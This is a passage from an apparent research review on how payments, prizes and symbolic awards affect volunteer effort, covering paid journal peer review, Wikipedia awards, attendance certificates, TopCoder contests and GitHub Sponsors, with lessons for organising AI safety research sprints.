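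Editors saw no difference in quality, but they rated only 205 of the 333 reports. If they tended to skip the weakest reports, the ratings would understate any decline. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract by Cotton and colleagues, gives a median score of 75 out of 100 both with and without payment. The middle half of the scores ran from 66 to 90 with payment and from 70 to 85 without. Payment might have brought in more poor reports and more excellent ones, though chance could also explain the wider spread.

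The extra reviews were expensive because the journal also paid people who would have reviewed for free. At the unpaid rate, the 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews. The journal paid $51,500 for 206, about 31 more, so each extra review cost roughly $1,650. It might have gotten the same 31 by sending about 74 more unpaid invitations, though finding those reviewers would have taken time. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

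#### What alternating blocks can and cannot show

An alternating design is easy to run. The journal needs a calendar and two versions of a letter, and nobody has to track which reviewer is in which group. It is also better than comparing the months before and after a change, because if reviewers get busier over the winter, that affects both paid and unpaid blocks.

One weakness is that six months contain only about a dozen fortnightly blocks, and a large conference or a wave of flu affects every invitation sent in the same block. The odds of a completed review were 1.36 times as high with payment, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.84. That interval is almost exactly what you would get by treating the 715 invitations as unrelated, so it seems to make little allowance for differences between fortnights. Since it only just excludes 1, even a modest allowance could make the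 result statistically insignificant.

The same reviewer can also receive both paid and unpaid invitations. Someone who earned $250 in October may be less inclined to accept an unpaid invitation in November. That would be a harmful effect of payment, but it would make payment look more beneficial by lowering the completion rate in the unpaid blocks. Chetty and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each referee in one group throughout.

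An organiser who alternated sprints with and without prizes would face the same two problems more severely. A monthly series has only twelve events a year, and the regulars would quickly notice the pattern and could save their effort for the months with prizes.

### Reviewers under contract

The most striking figures come from *Biology Open*, a journal owned by the non-profit publisher The Company of Biologists. *Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) reports a pilot with 20 manuscripts in the second half of 2024. Authors received a first decision with reviews after 4.6 business days on average. Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*, which relays a report in *Nature*, gives 38 days for unpaid reviews.

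Before the pilot began, the journal recruited 80 reviewers. According to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), some were freelancers who received £220 per manuscript, while others received a retainer of £600 a quarter to review up to three manuscripts. Freelancers had one business day to accept or decline, and all reviewers had four working days to send their reports. Paying per manuscript proved more cost-effective, presumably because the journal has to pay a retainer even when it has no manuscripts to send. A stipend for a volunteer programme has the same disadvantage when there is little work to do.

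The journal expanded the scheme in 2025. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports an average of 5.5 working days for papers in the scheme and 37.7 for the rest. Reviewers in the scheme accepted 67 percent of invitations, and 98 percent of those who accepted delivered a report. Outside the scheme, the figures were 23 percent and 87 percent.

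These comparisons can't isolate the effect of money, because the journal changed several other things at the same time:

- **The reviewers.** The paid reviewers had applied to a pool and committed themselves to fast replies. People who expected to be slow had good reason not to apply.
- **The search.** With an acceptance rate of 23 percent, an editor needs about nine invitations to find two reviewers, and many of those invited never answer. At 67 percent, three are enough. Much of the 38 days may have gone on looking for reviewers rather than waiting for reports.
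- **The deadline.** Four working days is far shorter than most journals allow, and Chetty and colleagues found that a shorter deadline speeds up referees without any payment.
- **The manuscripts.** The pilot took papers from two of the journal's ten editors. Later, as Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, explains, the papers outside the scheme included those for which the pool had no suitable expert, and some that had come from sister journals.

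A fairer test would be to recruit one pool of willing reviewers under the same deadline and randomly choose which of them to pay. As it stands, the scheme shows that a journal can review papers in a week, but not how much the £220 contributed.

The evidence on quality has similar limits. In the expanded scheme, editors gave fewer low scores to paid reviews. But reviewers were paid only if their reports were acceptable as well as on time, which gave them an incentive to take care that was missing from the other two trials. A critique on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, points out that the editors also knew which reviews the journal had paid for, at least in the pilot. They might well have judged those reviews kindly after spending weeks setting up the scheme.

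### Were these token payments?

The implied hourly rate depends on how long a review takes. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, assume six hours per review, after finding surveys that gave five, six and 8.5 hours. *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations* found a median of three hours at three journals, though most of the reviews were for the medical journal *BMJ Open*. Evaluators for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research papers, report a median of eight hours.

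| Payment per review | If it takes 3 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (*Journal of Public Economics*) | $33 an hour | $17 | $13 |
| $250 (*Critical Care Medicine*) | $83 | $42 | $31 |
| £220, about $284 (*Biology Open*) | $95 | $47 | $36 |

Aczel and colleagues put the average hourly wage of American reviewers at about $69. If a review takes six hours, $100 pays about a quarter of that hourly rate, which makes it a token payment. Since only 66 percent of the paid group met the deadline, the expected rate was about $11 an hour. A payment of $250 comes to 60 percent of the average wage if a review takes six hours, and more than the full wage if it takes three. That is more than a token payment for an average academic, but it may be a token for a senior intensive-care doctor, who probably earns much more.

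*The present and future of peer review* argues that journals often offer token payments too small to meaningfully change reviewers' incentives. The $100 card is a counterexample, since it led more referees to accept review requests and shortened reviews by more than a week.

But the hourly rate understates how generous the card was. Most referees who accepted would have written the report anyway, as the four-week group did without payment. To earn the card, they only had to finish sooner. A hundred dollars is very good pay for doing six hours of expert work a week earlier, even though it would be poor pay for the work itself. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether volunteers would feel insulted by a payment that is small for the work involved. A payment for finishing a sprint report on time would be similar to the card. But $100 for an entire three-month project would be payment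 for far more work, and an organiser can learn little from the referees' reaction about how volunteers would respond to it.

### If every journal paid

Each trial tested payment at one journal while most others paid nothing. The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing argues in *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) that the benefits may not survive if payment becomes normal. A researcher who gets one paid invitation can give it priority and let the unpaid ones wait. If every invitation is paid, researchers cannot prioritize them all unless they put reviewing ahead of their own research and teaching, which Rohlfing thinks is unlikely. Researchers might also become choosier, leaving some papers with no reviewers.

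Chetty and colleagues checked whether the gift card pulled effort away from 20 other journals from the same publisher and found no noticeable effect. Referees who had been in the gift card group accepted 61.8 percent of those journals' invitations and took a median of 57 days, compared with 60.6 percent and 56.5 days for the four-week group. The extra time may have come from the referees' own research or their evenings. The lack of an effect on other journals is evidence against Rohlfing's account of what happens when one journal pays, but nobody has tested what happens when most of them do.

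Cost is another obstacle. In *Reply to Gorelick and Kunst*, Moles, Bonser and colleagues (2026) put the additional cost of *Biology Open*'s scheme at £693 to £760 per manuscript once it was running, and they expect journals to pass such costs on to authors. If a journal accepts one paper in five and charges only for accepted papers, the charge would be about £3,500 per paper. The arithmetic is right, though Moles and colleagues have a reason to stress the drawbacks of money because they advocate a rival scheme in which researchers earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other people's.

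They also point out that a flat fee affects referees differently depending on their income. Those who need the money have a reason to accept every invitation, including ones outside their expertise, while a well-paid professor may hardly notice the fee. A flat payment could change who takes part in AI safety sprints more than it changes who referees for a journal, because sprints draw people from countries with very different wages, while a journal's editor decides whom to invite.

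The mathematical model in Bergstrom and Gross (2026), *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, suggests that journals suffer because they have no wage to raise when reviewers are scarce. But the paper also warns that payment could turn reviewing into a commodity and reduce the supply of good volunteer work. Trials so far have not detected this loss. However, if it would come from weakening a shared belief that reviewing is a favour to colleagues, a trial at one journal would be unlikely to reveal it, because referees would still do most of their reviews unpaid.

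## Symbolic awards for Wikipedia editors

An award with no cash value can't make a favour look like badly paid work, so it may be a safer way to thank volunteers than a small payment. The best evidence comes from Wikipedia. Its volunteer editors mostly use pseudonyms, so an award does little for their careers, unlike a programmer's public reputation score. Because the site also records every edit, researchers can measure how recognition alone affects their work.

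### The Edelweiss award

Many newcomers to Wikipedia soon stop editing. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) tested whether an award would keep more of them editing the German-language site. The experiment ran for 11 monthly rounds, starting in September 2012.

About 3,000 people made their first edit to an article each month. A script kept only unblocked accounts that had edited at least twice, with at least five days between their first and last edit. About 500 remained, and a manual check then removed vandals, advertisers, duplicate accounts and people who had no article edits left on the site. Gallus drew 150 winners at random from the remaining 370 or so newcomers.

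Each winner received a picture of a medal, with an edelweiss and a gold star, on the page where other editors leave them messages. Anyone could see it, and an official page listed the winners' pseudonyms. Winners were told that more than 4,000 newcomers had joined the previous month, but not that the winners had been chosen at random. The award came from a group of respected editors working under Wikipedia's Swiss portal, which gave it some prestige. Newcomers who did not win probably never heard of it.

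In the following month, 42 percent of the 1,617 award winners made at least one edit, compared with 35 percent of the 2,390 other eligible newcomers. The difference is 7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 4 to 10), or a 20 percent increase over the baseline.

Some winners may have come back only to say thank you. Excluding edits to the award page and to people's own pages, the difference falls to 5 percentage points. Counting only edits to articles, it is 4 points (36 versus 32 percent).

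Gallus also left out people whom Wikipedia later blocked, who made up 2 percent of the winners and 3 percent of the non-winners. Their exclusion can't explain the result, because the gap would still have been about 4 points even if all the blocked non-winners had been active in that first month and none of the blocked winners had.

| Period after the award | Winners active | Others active | Difference |
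|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 52% | 47% | 5 points |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% | 3 points |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% | 3 points |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% | 3 points |
| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% | 1 to 2 points, not significant |

An editor who made one edit in three months counted as active, so the first-quarter figures are higher than the first-month figures. The fifth-quarter result is too imprecise to tell whether the effect had ended or only shrunk a little.

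Further awards and more contact with other editors may have contributed to the lasting difference. The project's members picked some of the winners for a second star about two months after the first award and a third after about five months, based on their work. In the first month, 19 percent of winners wrote on discussion pages, compared with 13 percent of non-winners, although winners had also been slightly more likely to do so before the award (41 against 38 percent).

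Gallus suggests that the award made newcomers feel part of the community, raised their status, recognised their effort and showed them that somebody was looking at their individual work. One winner had intended to make only occasional corrections, but wrote after the award that they were now working on their first article. Only 94 winners displayed the award on their profile, so showing off was probably not the main motive, though some may have left it off to avoid seeming vain.

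The first-month effect deserves more confidence than Gallus's calculation suggests. Gallus warns against reading too much into one surprising experiment, and calculates that someone who had thought the effect had a 5 percent chance of being real should now put that chance at about 50 percent. This assumes the result only just reached the usual cutoff for significance, but chance alone would produce a 7-point gap far less than one time in a thousand.

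The support of established editors probably mattered. Gallus planned the award with them in phone calls and regular meetings. Bayer points out in *Barnstar-like awards increase new editor retention* that researchers withdrew a similar proposal on the English-language site after its editors objected.

### Barnstars and thanks

Wikipedia editors also reward one another informally. Any editor can post a barnstar, a small picture with a message of appreciation, on another editor's page. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) started with the 144,120 people who had edited the English-language site in the previous month, kept the most productive 1 percent, and removed administrators and anyone who already had a barnstar. They drew 200 of the remaining editors at random, gave 100 of them a barnstar, and followed all 200 for 90 days.

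Five of the recipients made no further edits, compared with 14 of the others (p = 0.030). The recipients' median total of article edits was 2.94 times what they had made in the month before the award, compared with 2.21 times for the others.

Restivo and van de Rijt report this as a 60 percent increase, but 2.94 is only 33 percent more than 2.21. The 60 percent is correct if both totals include the month before the award, because subtracting 1 from each leaves 1.94 and 1.21, a difference of 60 percent. The paper is inconsistent about what the totals include. Either way, the barnstar slowed a decline rather than raising effort, since an editor who kept up their earlier pace for 90 days would have made three times as many edits as in the month before.

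Twelve recipients later received more barnstars from other editors, compared with two people in the other group. These twelve had not been more productive than the other recipients, so the first barnstar itself may have drawn attention to them.

In a follow-up published in 2014, Restivo and van de Rijt included less active editors, 200 between the 91st and 95th percentiles of productivity and 200 between the 95th and 99th. Barnstars did not make either group more productive, and recipients were more likely to stop editing than people who got nothing. Many people in these groups may never have seen their barnstar, because 67 of the 200 in the lower group and 37 of the 200 in the upper group made no edits after the experiment began. But excluding them did not change the productivity result.

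As in the first experiment, only the top 1 percent of editors did more work after receiving a barnstar. This may not be independent confirmation, because in both experiments 19 of the 200 people in that group made no further edits, and they may be the same people.

It is not obvious why an award would help beginners and the most active editors but not those in between. Beginners may need a sign that they belong, while moderately active editors may take a barnstar to mean they have done their share. The awards also differed in that the Edelweiss came from a named group of respected editors, whereas Gallus notes that the barnstars in the follow-up were anonymous. About 100 people received a barnstar at each level, so chance could also explain part of the pattern.

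A simple thank-you had a smaller effect. Nieman Lab's *Giving thanks isn't just for Turkey Day* (2020) describes an experiment by Nathan Matias and colleagues with 15,558 new and experienced editors on the Arabic, German, Persian and Polish Wikipedias. The researchers asked volunteers to thank half of these editors through a button that sends a private message. This raised the share of editors still active two weeks later by 2 percentage points on average. On the Arabic Wikipedia, it rose from 11 to 13 percent. Editors in the thanked group also sent 43 percent more thanks to others. They did not spend detectably more time editing over six weeks, and the researchers think any true difference is very likely less than three minutes a week.

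*Receiving thanks increases retention, but not the time contributed to Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2020) reports that the volunteers could decide not to thank someone after seeing their edits. The 2 points are therefore an average over people who were thanked and people who were not, and an actual thank-you may have a somewhat larger effect. The paper also reports an earlier study that found a strong link between thanks and later activity, but that study was observational, and busy editors have more edits for others to thank them for.

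In another experiment, the same team asked experienced editors to send four thank-yous each. Sending them did not make the editors more active or significantly more positive about their own work. If a programme asks mentors to thank volunteers, the benefit will therefore probably go to the volunteers rather than the mentors.

### What makes an award worth having

Gallus, Campbell and Gneezy (2025), in *Awards*, provide a framework for comparing awards. It divides their value into three parts:

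- the tangible part, such as cash, a gift or time off;
- the signal to others, meaning what an audience learns about the winner;
- the signal to oneself, meaning what winners learn about their own ability or character.

An award's signals depend on who sees it, how few people win it, who gives it and how they choose the winners. People learn more about a winner from an award when they can't easily judge the work themselves, which is often the case in AI safety research. An employer who can't evaluate a report on deceptive models can still understand that three experts ranked it first.

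A certificate for everyone who finishes a weekend sprint would have no tangible value and would show others only that the recipient finished. It may still show a beginner that they can do research, much as the Edelweiss award showed new editors that somebody valued their work. A certificate for only the five best reports, signed by well-known researchers, would send a stronger signal to both the winners and others, but most people wouldn't get one.

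A $50 prize for the best report sends much the same signals as a certificate would, because both depend on the judges' opinion. The cash adds a little tangible value, but it could also make those signals less flattering, as in Bénabou and Tirole's image model.

A large sum can help establish a new award, because it attracts attention and strong competitors. Gallus and colleagues suggest that this happened with the Nobel Prize, where the honour now seems to matter more than the money. A $50 prize is too small to have this effect.

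Gallus and colleagues summarise a field experiment by Lourenço (2016) with 352 part-time sales representatives, who could earn a certificate, a bonus of $10 to $30, or both for meeting sales goals. Each reward raised sales, but the two together raised them by less than the sum of their separate effects. An organiser who already gives a respected certificate may therefore gain little by adding a small payment, though volunteers could respond differently from these paid workers.

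Public recognition can make an award much more motivating. Neckermann and Frey (2013) asked researchers how willing they would be to share knowledge with colleagues under various hypothetical awards. Adding a ceremony increased their stated willingness as much as raising the prize from nothing to $1,000. Blood donors' actual behaviour points the same way. Lacetera and Macis (2010) found that donors gave more often as they approached a medal only if the medal came with a ceremony and a mention in the local newspaper. Publicity can also put people off, as it did the journal referees who declined to review when their turnaround times would be posted online.

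Gallus and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of awards and classified 26 as showing positive effects, seven negative and four mixed. The 70 percent share of positive results is not a reliable estimate of how often awards work, because of publication bias and because organisations rarely let researchers test an award they expect to fail. Most of the studies did not measure the three parts separately, so the review's judgments about which part mattered are partly guesswork.

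### Certificates that lowered attendance

Schools in the United States often give awards for perfect attendance. Robinson, Gallus and colleagues (2021), in *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, tested the practice on 15,329 Californian students, aged about 11 to 18, who had each gone at least one month that autumn without an absence. In late January, a third received a surprise letter at home with a certificate for their perfect month. Another third received a letter promising a certificate if they missed no school in February. The rest received nothing. Both letters said that the school authorities would not offer the award again that year.

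Students who received nothing missed an average of 0.72 days in February. Those given the surprise certificate missed about 0.06 days more, an increase of 8 percent. The promised certificate made no difference on average in February. In March, when there was nothing left to earn, students who had been promised it missed 9 percent more school than those who had received nothing. Postponed absences don't explain this increase, because these students had missed no less school in February.

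These effects are small, and the harm from the surprise certificate was no longer significant by March. The researchers had planned the February comparison in advance, but the March one was exploratory. Still, the results contradicted the researchers' expectations, and only 2 percent of the teachers and 2 percent of the district leaders in a survey predicted that a surprise certificate would reduce attendance.

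Robinson and colleagues think students took the wrong message from the awards. If a school celebrates a month without absences, students may conclude that the school doesn't expect one. Students who receive a surprise certificate also learn that they have already done more than their classmates, so they feel free to relax. The harm was concentrated among students with poor grades, who missed 0.13 more days after the surprise certificate. That fits the explanation, because praise from the school probably surprised them more, but the researchers had grades or test scores for only 42 percent of the students.

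Robinson told Quartz that awards may do harm when they reward something people should be doing anyway, but was hesitant to generalise. Nobody expects a volunteer to spend a weekend on AI safety, so a certificate for finishing a sprint is less likely to backfire this way. An award for attending every weekly meeting with a mentor is riskier, since it suggests that most people skip some.

### Surprise and announced awards

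An announced award gives people something to work towards, but it can also feel controlling, and the incentive disappears once they have won or the offer has ended. A surprise award can't affect the work it rewards, because people learn of it only afterwards. Any effect on their later work must come from how they interpret the award.

Surprise awards may have had such different results because some recipients learn more from them than others. The awards helped new Wikipedia editors, made no difference to the nursery children who liked drawing, and slightly reduced attendance among the Californian students. New editors often don't know whether their work is any good, so recognition gives them useful information. Students already know whether they went to school, so they mainly learn from the certificate that others went less. First-time AI safety researchers are more like the new editors,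 provided that the award is for their research and comes with an explanation of what was good about it.

Announced awards can work for volunteers too. Gallus and colleagues describe an experiment with 384,168 members of IBM's World Community Grid, who donate spare computer power to science. Offering badges for recruiting new members more than doubled the number of people who recruited anyone. The version in which the first badge was hardest to earn worked best. But badges can also shift effort towards the activities they reward. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, users did more of what counted towards a badge as they got close to earning it.

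### Missing out and easing off

The Edelweiss experiment could not measure disappointment among editors who didn't win, because they didn't know there was anything to win. Sprint participants do know, and at the event that included the Bogotá hub, more than nine in ten reports received no recognition.

Gallus and colleagues review several studies of people who missed out on awards. At one company, employees who lost an employee-of-the-year award after colleagues had nominated them became less responsive to requests from the winners, especially those on their own team, but over time became more responsive to everyone else. On the review site Yelp, people who deserved an "Elite" badge but never got one put in less effort and wrote fewer reviews. Gallus and colleagues list the Yelp study among the positive ones because first-time winners did more. The effect on losers could matter more to an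 organiser, since they usually far outnumber winners.

Missing out on an award can also make people work harder. In an experiment by Bradler and colleagues (2016), recognising the best three workers in a group of eight raised later performance substantially, mostly because the other five worked harder. Among 314 trainee health workers in Zambia, awards had no detectable net effect on test scores. The prospect of recognition helped, but comparison with classmates discouraged the weaker trainees, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out.

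Winners sometimes ease off as well. The most convincing evidence comes from 1,837 new salespeople at an insurance company with a "best rookie" award. Those who narrowly won earned less commission in the next quarter than before, while those who narrowly lost earned about the same as before. Luck largely decides who narrowly wins or loses, so the award probably caused the drop.

The evidence on referees is closer to volunteer research but less certain. After winning an award from Publons, a site where researchers record their journal reviews, referees reviewed about four fewer manuscripts on average than similar non-winners. Referees who win for an exceptional number of reviews would probably slow down anyway, and the comparison may not fully correct for this. Lower output is also not always a loss. Mathematicians publish less after winning the Fields Medal, partly because they begin to explore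 unfamiliar topics.

An award for routine behaviour can also demotivate people who never needed one. One plant of an industrial laundry company entered employees with good attendance into a monthly draw for a $75 gift card. Employees who had often been late improved, but reliable employees lost motivation and performed worse, even on tasks unrelated to the award. Only one plant ran the scheme, with four others for comparison, so something else at that plant could have contributed. Still, volunteers who already come to every session are more like the reliable employees, so an attendance prize could reduce their effort.

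## Cash in open-source software and programming contests

Money is common in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change, unlike on Wikipedia, where most editors are unpaid. A volunteer who fixes bugs for fun may work on the same project as an engineer whose employer pays for such fixes and a stranger who hopes to win a prize for one. Research sprints have a similar mix when salaried researchers mentor unpaid newcomers and a few teams win cash. In both settings, paying one person can affect others who never receive any money.

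### The GNOME bounties

GNOME is a free desktop for Linux computers. In the mid-2000s, the board of its foundation discussed bounties, payments to whoever completes a particular task. Luis Villa agreed to look into the research for the board and wrote it up in a June 2006 blog post, *crowding out of intrinsic motivations*.

Villa had heard that volunteers can work less once they are paid, and worried that the damage might be permanent. In one example, Israeli child-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Fining parents is very different from paying programmers, but GNOME could not easily have reversed a similar loss of volunteer effort.

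Villa also asked whether two colleagues, Elijah and Olav, would lose some of their own motivation if GNOME offered Villa money to work on bugs. Most research on crowding out ignores this effect on unpaid colleagues, and Villa had found no studies of it. Anecdotes suggested that colleagues would not lose motivation, but Villa thought that might be because a full-time job is so different from volunteering. The anecdotes may therefore not apply to bounties, which pay one person for the kind of evening work that others do for free.

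Elijah and Olav might leave the bug to the person with the bounty and work on something else, which would do the project little harm. Or they might think the arrangement unfair, or start to see their own hours as badly paid, and do less of everything. An organiser who saw them fix fewer bugs would have to look at the rest of their work to tell which had happened.

Villa decided that the evidence was too weak to give GNOME clear rules, and recommended more research before it substantially expanded payments to volunteers.

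### What contributors report

*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Parisa Omidmand and Saeed Nosratabadi, covers 41 studies. Its main analysis uses 29 samples with 9,632 people. Eighteen come from open-source software, and most of the others come from online contests, citizen science and online communities.

Money and effort had a correlation of 0.25, about the same as enjoyment and effort (0.24). Money and enjoyment had a modest positive correlation of 0.21, although Omidmand and Nosratabadi had expected a negative one based on crowding theory. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for money has about a 57 percent chance of being in the top half for enjoyment, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

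"Money" here covers both actual pay, which had a correlation of 0.34 with effort, and expecting or wanting money, which had a correlation of only 0.17. The difference is probably because an employer sets aside working hours for the project, whereas a hobbyist who would like to earn something still has to find free time. Money was also more closely related to effort in open-source software (0.32) than in other settings (0.05), perhaps because a contest pays only its winners. The 0.05 figure comes from just three samples, so it is weak evidence that prizes do little.

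Wanting a good reputation was associated with more effort on platforms that display points, ranks or badges (0.35, from eight samples), but not on platforms without them (0.00, from three). People who want recognition may work harder where others can see what they do. The two kinds of platform also differ in other ways, so a trial that randomly showed or hid people's records would give stronger evidence.

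People's plans were a poor guide to how much they worked, especially when their motive was altruism. Altruism correlated at 0.53 with the intention to keep contributing but only 0.21 with effort. For money, both correlations were 0.25. These comparisons mostly involve different groups of people, and one unusually high correlation in a dissertation inflates the altruism figure. Still, an organiser who asks participants at the end of a weekend event whether they will be back should expect fewer to return than say they will.

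### How sorting can hide crowding out

The positive correlation between money and enjoyment is compatible with crowding out. Suppose four volunteers rate their enjoyment at 9, 8, 5 and 4. A company hires the two who enjoy the work most, and being paid lowers each of their ratings by 2 points. The employees now rate their enjoyment at 7 and 6, while the remaining volunteers still rate theirs at 5 and 4. In a survey, the paid programmers would report more enjoyment than the volunteers, with an average of 6.5 compared with 4.5, even though pay reduced the enjoyment of everyone who received it.

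Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggest that this kind of sorting may explain their result, because firms may hire volunteers who already enjoy the work. Survey habits could also contribute. Some people agree strongly with every statement, so those who say they want money will also tend to say they have fun.

A more direct test seemed to favour crowding theory, but Omidmand and Nosratabadi rejected it as invalid. If money displaces enjoyment, enjoyment should predict effort less well where money is available. The correlation between enjoyment and effort was 0.10 in nine samples where contributors could earn something, and 0.51 in four where they could not. Their objection was that three of those four samples came from a single article, so anything unusual about its projects or questionnaire could have produced the whole difference.

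Even a test with more varied samples would compare different people on different platforms. To learn how pay affects a given programmer, researchers must either randomly assign who is offered it or follow the same person before and after payment.

### A thousand programmers and a medical kit

Boudreau and Lakhani (2012), in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, describe an experiment of the first kind. The 1,040 participants, all members of the programming contest website TopCoder, had ten days to write a program that would choose the contents of a medical kit for NASA's space missions. A good kit had to be small and light but cover enough emergencies that the crew would rarely have to come home early.

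The experiment tested the effects of cash and of letting people choose how they worked. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the programmers by skill, paired neighbours in the ranking, and asked one randomly chosen member of each pair whether they would rather compete alone or in a team. They assigned that person to the format they preferred and put the other member in the same format without asking. This produced two groups with the same range of skills, only one of which had chosen its format.

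Everyone then entered an online room of 20 people. In the solo rooms, each person competed against the other 19, while the team rooms had four competing teams of five. Boudreau and Lakhani randomly chose some of the rooms where people had stated a preference and offered a $1,000 prize in those rooms and the rooms matched to them, 24 in all. The winner of a solo room received $500 and the next four shared the rest, while the winning team in a team room voted on how to divide the money.

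Nobody knew beforehand whether their room would have a prize, so the room prizes could not affect who joined. Even programmers in rooms without a prize could win an overall prize of $1,000 and a visit to a Space Shuttle launch, so the experiment compared a good chance of winning cash with a very small one.

| Hours worked per person | Solo rooms | Team rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Format assigned without asking | 6.6 | 9.0 |
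| Format assigned by preference | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Gain from assigning by preference | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| Gain from a room prize | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The room prize raised the average time worked from roughly 6 or 7 hours to about 16. It was worth $50 per person, or about $3 per hour worked, which is a token payment for skilled programmers. Each extra hour cost only about $5 in prize money. This result is evidence against the idea that small cash prizes generally put skilled people off.

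The nine-hour estimate is less certain than it looks. Programmers reported their own hours, though the website's count of their submissions in the solo rooms supported the same conclusion. People in a solo room could also see one another's scores, so one determined competitor might have spurred on the other 19. The published margins of error don't account for this. The effect would probably remain after correcting for it, but the plausible range is wider than Boudreau and Lakhani report.

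Disappointment could also have exaggerated the effect. If programmers knew that some rooms had prizes, those in rooms without them may have worked less than they would have if room prizes had never been mentioned. Similarly, an offer of $0 in the electric shock experiment seemed worse alongside paid offers.

#### Better programs as well as longer hours

In the NASA contest, an automated test scored each program on how well it performed, not on its length. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, the prize roughly doubled average performance among the 516 programmers in the solo rooms. Some of that gain may have come from more people submitting a working program, rather than from better work by those who would have submitted one anyway.

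Extra hours may help a sprint report less than they helped TopCoder entries, just as they did little for the students in Toulouse. TopCoder programmers could submit as often as they liked and learn their score almost immediately, so they could use the extra time to fix mistakes. A team studying whether a model deceives its users might spend nine more hours on a flawed experiment and not learn of the flaw until the judges read the report.

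#### People who like contests

In the solo rooms, assigning people by preference raised effort almost as much as the prize did. *High Incentives, Sorting on Skills* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports that assigning people this way also doubled performance, entirely because they worked longer. Choosing people for their skill raised performance by only about 5 percent, according to Innovation Growth Lab. In the team rooms, the gain from assigning people by preference was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. Almost a third of the people in the team rooms who had been asked said they had no clear preference, which would make any benefit of choice harder to detect.

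Prizes may change who takes part, which complicates comparisons between events with and without them. An advertised prize may attract people who like contests and would work hard in one even for nothing. An organiser who sees more effort at the event with the prize could then attribute it to the money when the change in participants caused it. If the prize drives away people who dislike competing, the organiser could make the opposite mistake.

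A taste for contests does not easily explain the whole 8.3-hour gap. About half of the people who were asked preferred to compete alone, and presumably at least half of the people in the solo rooms who had not been asked felt the same way. If those who felt that way had worked 14.9 hours each, the unasked group would have averaged about 7.5 hours even if everyone else in it had done nothing. It averaged 6.6. Chance may account for some of the difference, but the people who were asked may also have worked harder because they had been consulted or because they faced keen rivals.

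Boudreau and Lakhani tested whether being consulted mattered by looking at people who had no preference. They estimated the effect at almost exactly zero, but with a margin of error of nearly nine hours either way, so asking participants how they want to work might have a large effect or none.

The experiment ended with the contest, so it can't show whether the prize affected anyone's later work. TopCoder's members were also used to competing, and cash in a contest probably seemed normal to them. The evidence on later effects comes from programmers who began receiving money for work they had already been doing for free.

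### Before and after sponsorship

GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, launched Sponsors in May 2019 to let companies and individuals pay developers for their open-source work. The programme has now reached $100 million, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) found that most sponsors give to show appreciation or to support the community. Some developers offer sponsors something in return, such as faster help with problems or an hour of advice, so a payment can be partly a thank-you and partly a fee.

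In *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023) followed the same developers month by month until June 2022. After GitHub Sponsors launched, developers who joined it started 54 percent more new projects than comparable developers who did not. Joining brings in no money unless a developer finds a sponsor, and only about a third of members had found one by the end of the study.

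The 54 percent figure probably overstates the programme's effect. Conti and colleagues counted anyone who had joined by June 2022 as a member from the start. A developer whose hobby turned into a serious commitment in 2020 would have had a good reason to join, so in some cases the extra work may have led to membership. The two groups followed similar trends before the launch, but that doesn't rule this out, because the extra work would have started later.

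In a second comparison, limited to members, developers started 16 percent fewer projects each month after their first sponsorship than the activity of unsponsored members would predict. They also opened fewer "issues", which are public notes about problems with the code. They changed code as often as before and showed no sign of leaving GitHub.

Conti and colleagues interpret the decline as crowding out. They also checked whether the small size of the payments caused it. GitHub had matched early members' sponsorship money for their first year, up to $5,000, so many of them lost half of this income when the matching ended. This had no detectable effect on their work. If crowding out did occur, it seems to have come from being paid at all rather than from the amount, which is the kind of effect *c* represents in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's formula.

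A simpler explanation is that sponsors often want someone to look after software they already use, which gives the developer a reason to maintain it instead of starting something new. Developers who had lost their enthusiasm would probably also have written less code.

Medappa, Tunc and Li, in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, find more support for the idea that payment changes which tasks people do. Sponsored developers did more maintenance, such as reviewing other people's changes, and on average proposed about as many changes of their own as before. But creative work declined among those most involved in the open-source community. This resembles the earlier evidence that payment reduces motivation more in people who are highly motivated to begin with.

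Sponsored developers also asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, where they were unpaid. They may have lost interest in helping strangers for free, or they may have had less time because they were attending to their sponsors. Either way, the people who would have read those answers lost out. An organiser who pays volunteers for one task should therefore monitor their unpaid work too, such as answering newcomers' questions or commenting on other teams' drafts.

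The effect on the amount of code is less clear. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found that sponsorship led to a short burst of activity and then a slight slowdown, whereas Conti and colleagues found no change. NBER's *Open-Source Software Creators* describes Conti and colleagues' study as evidence that financial rewards may discourage developers, but omits their judgement that the programme increased the number of new projects overall.

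### Maintainers who could not claim the bounty

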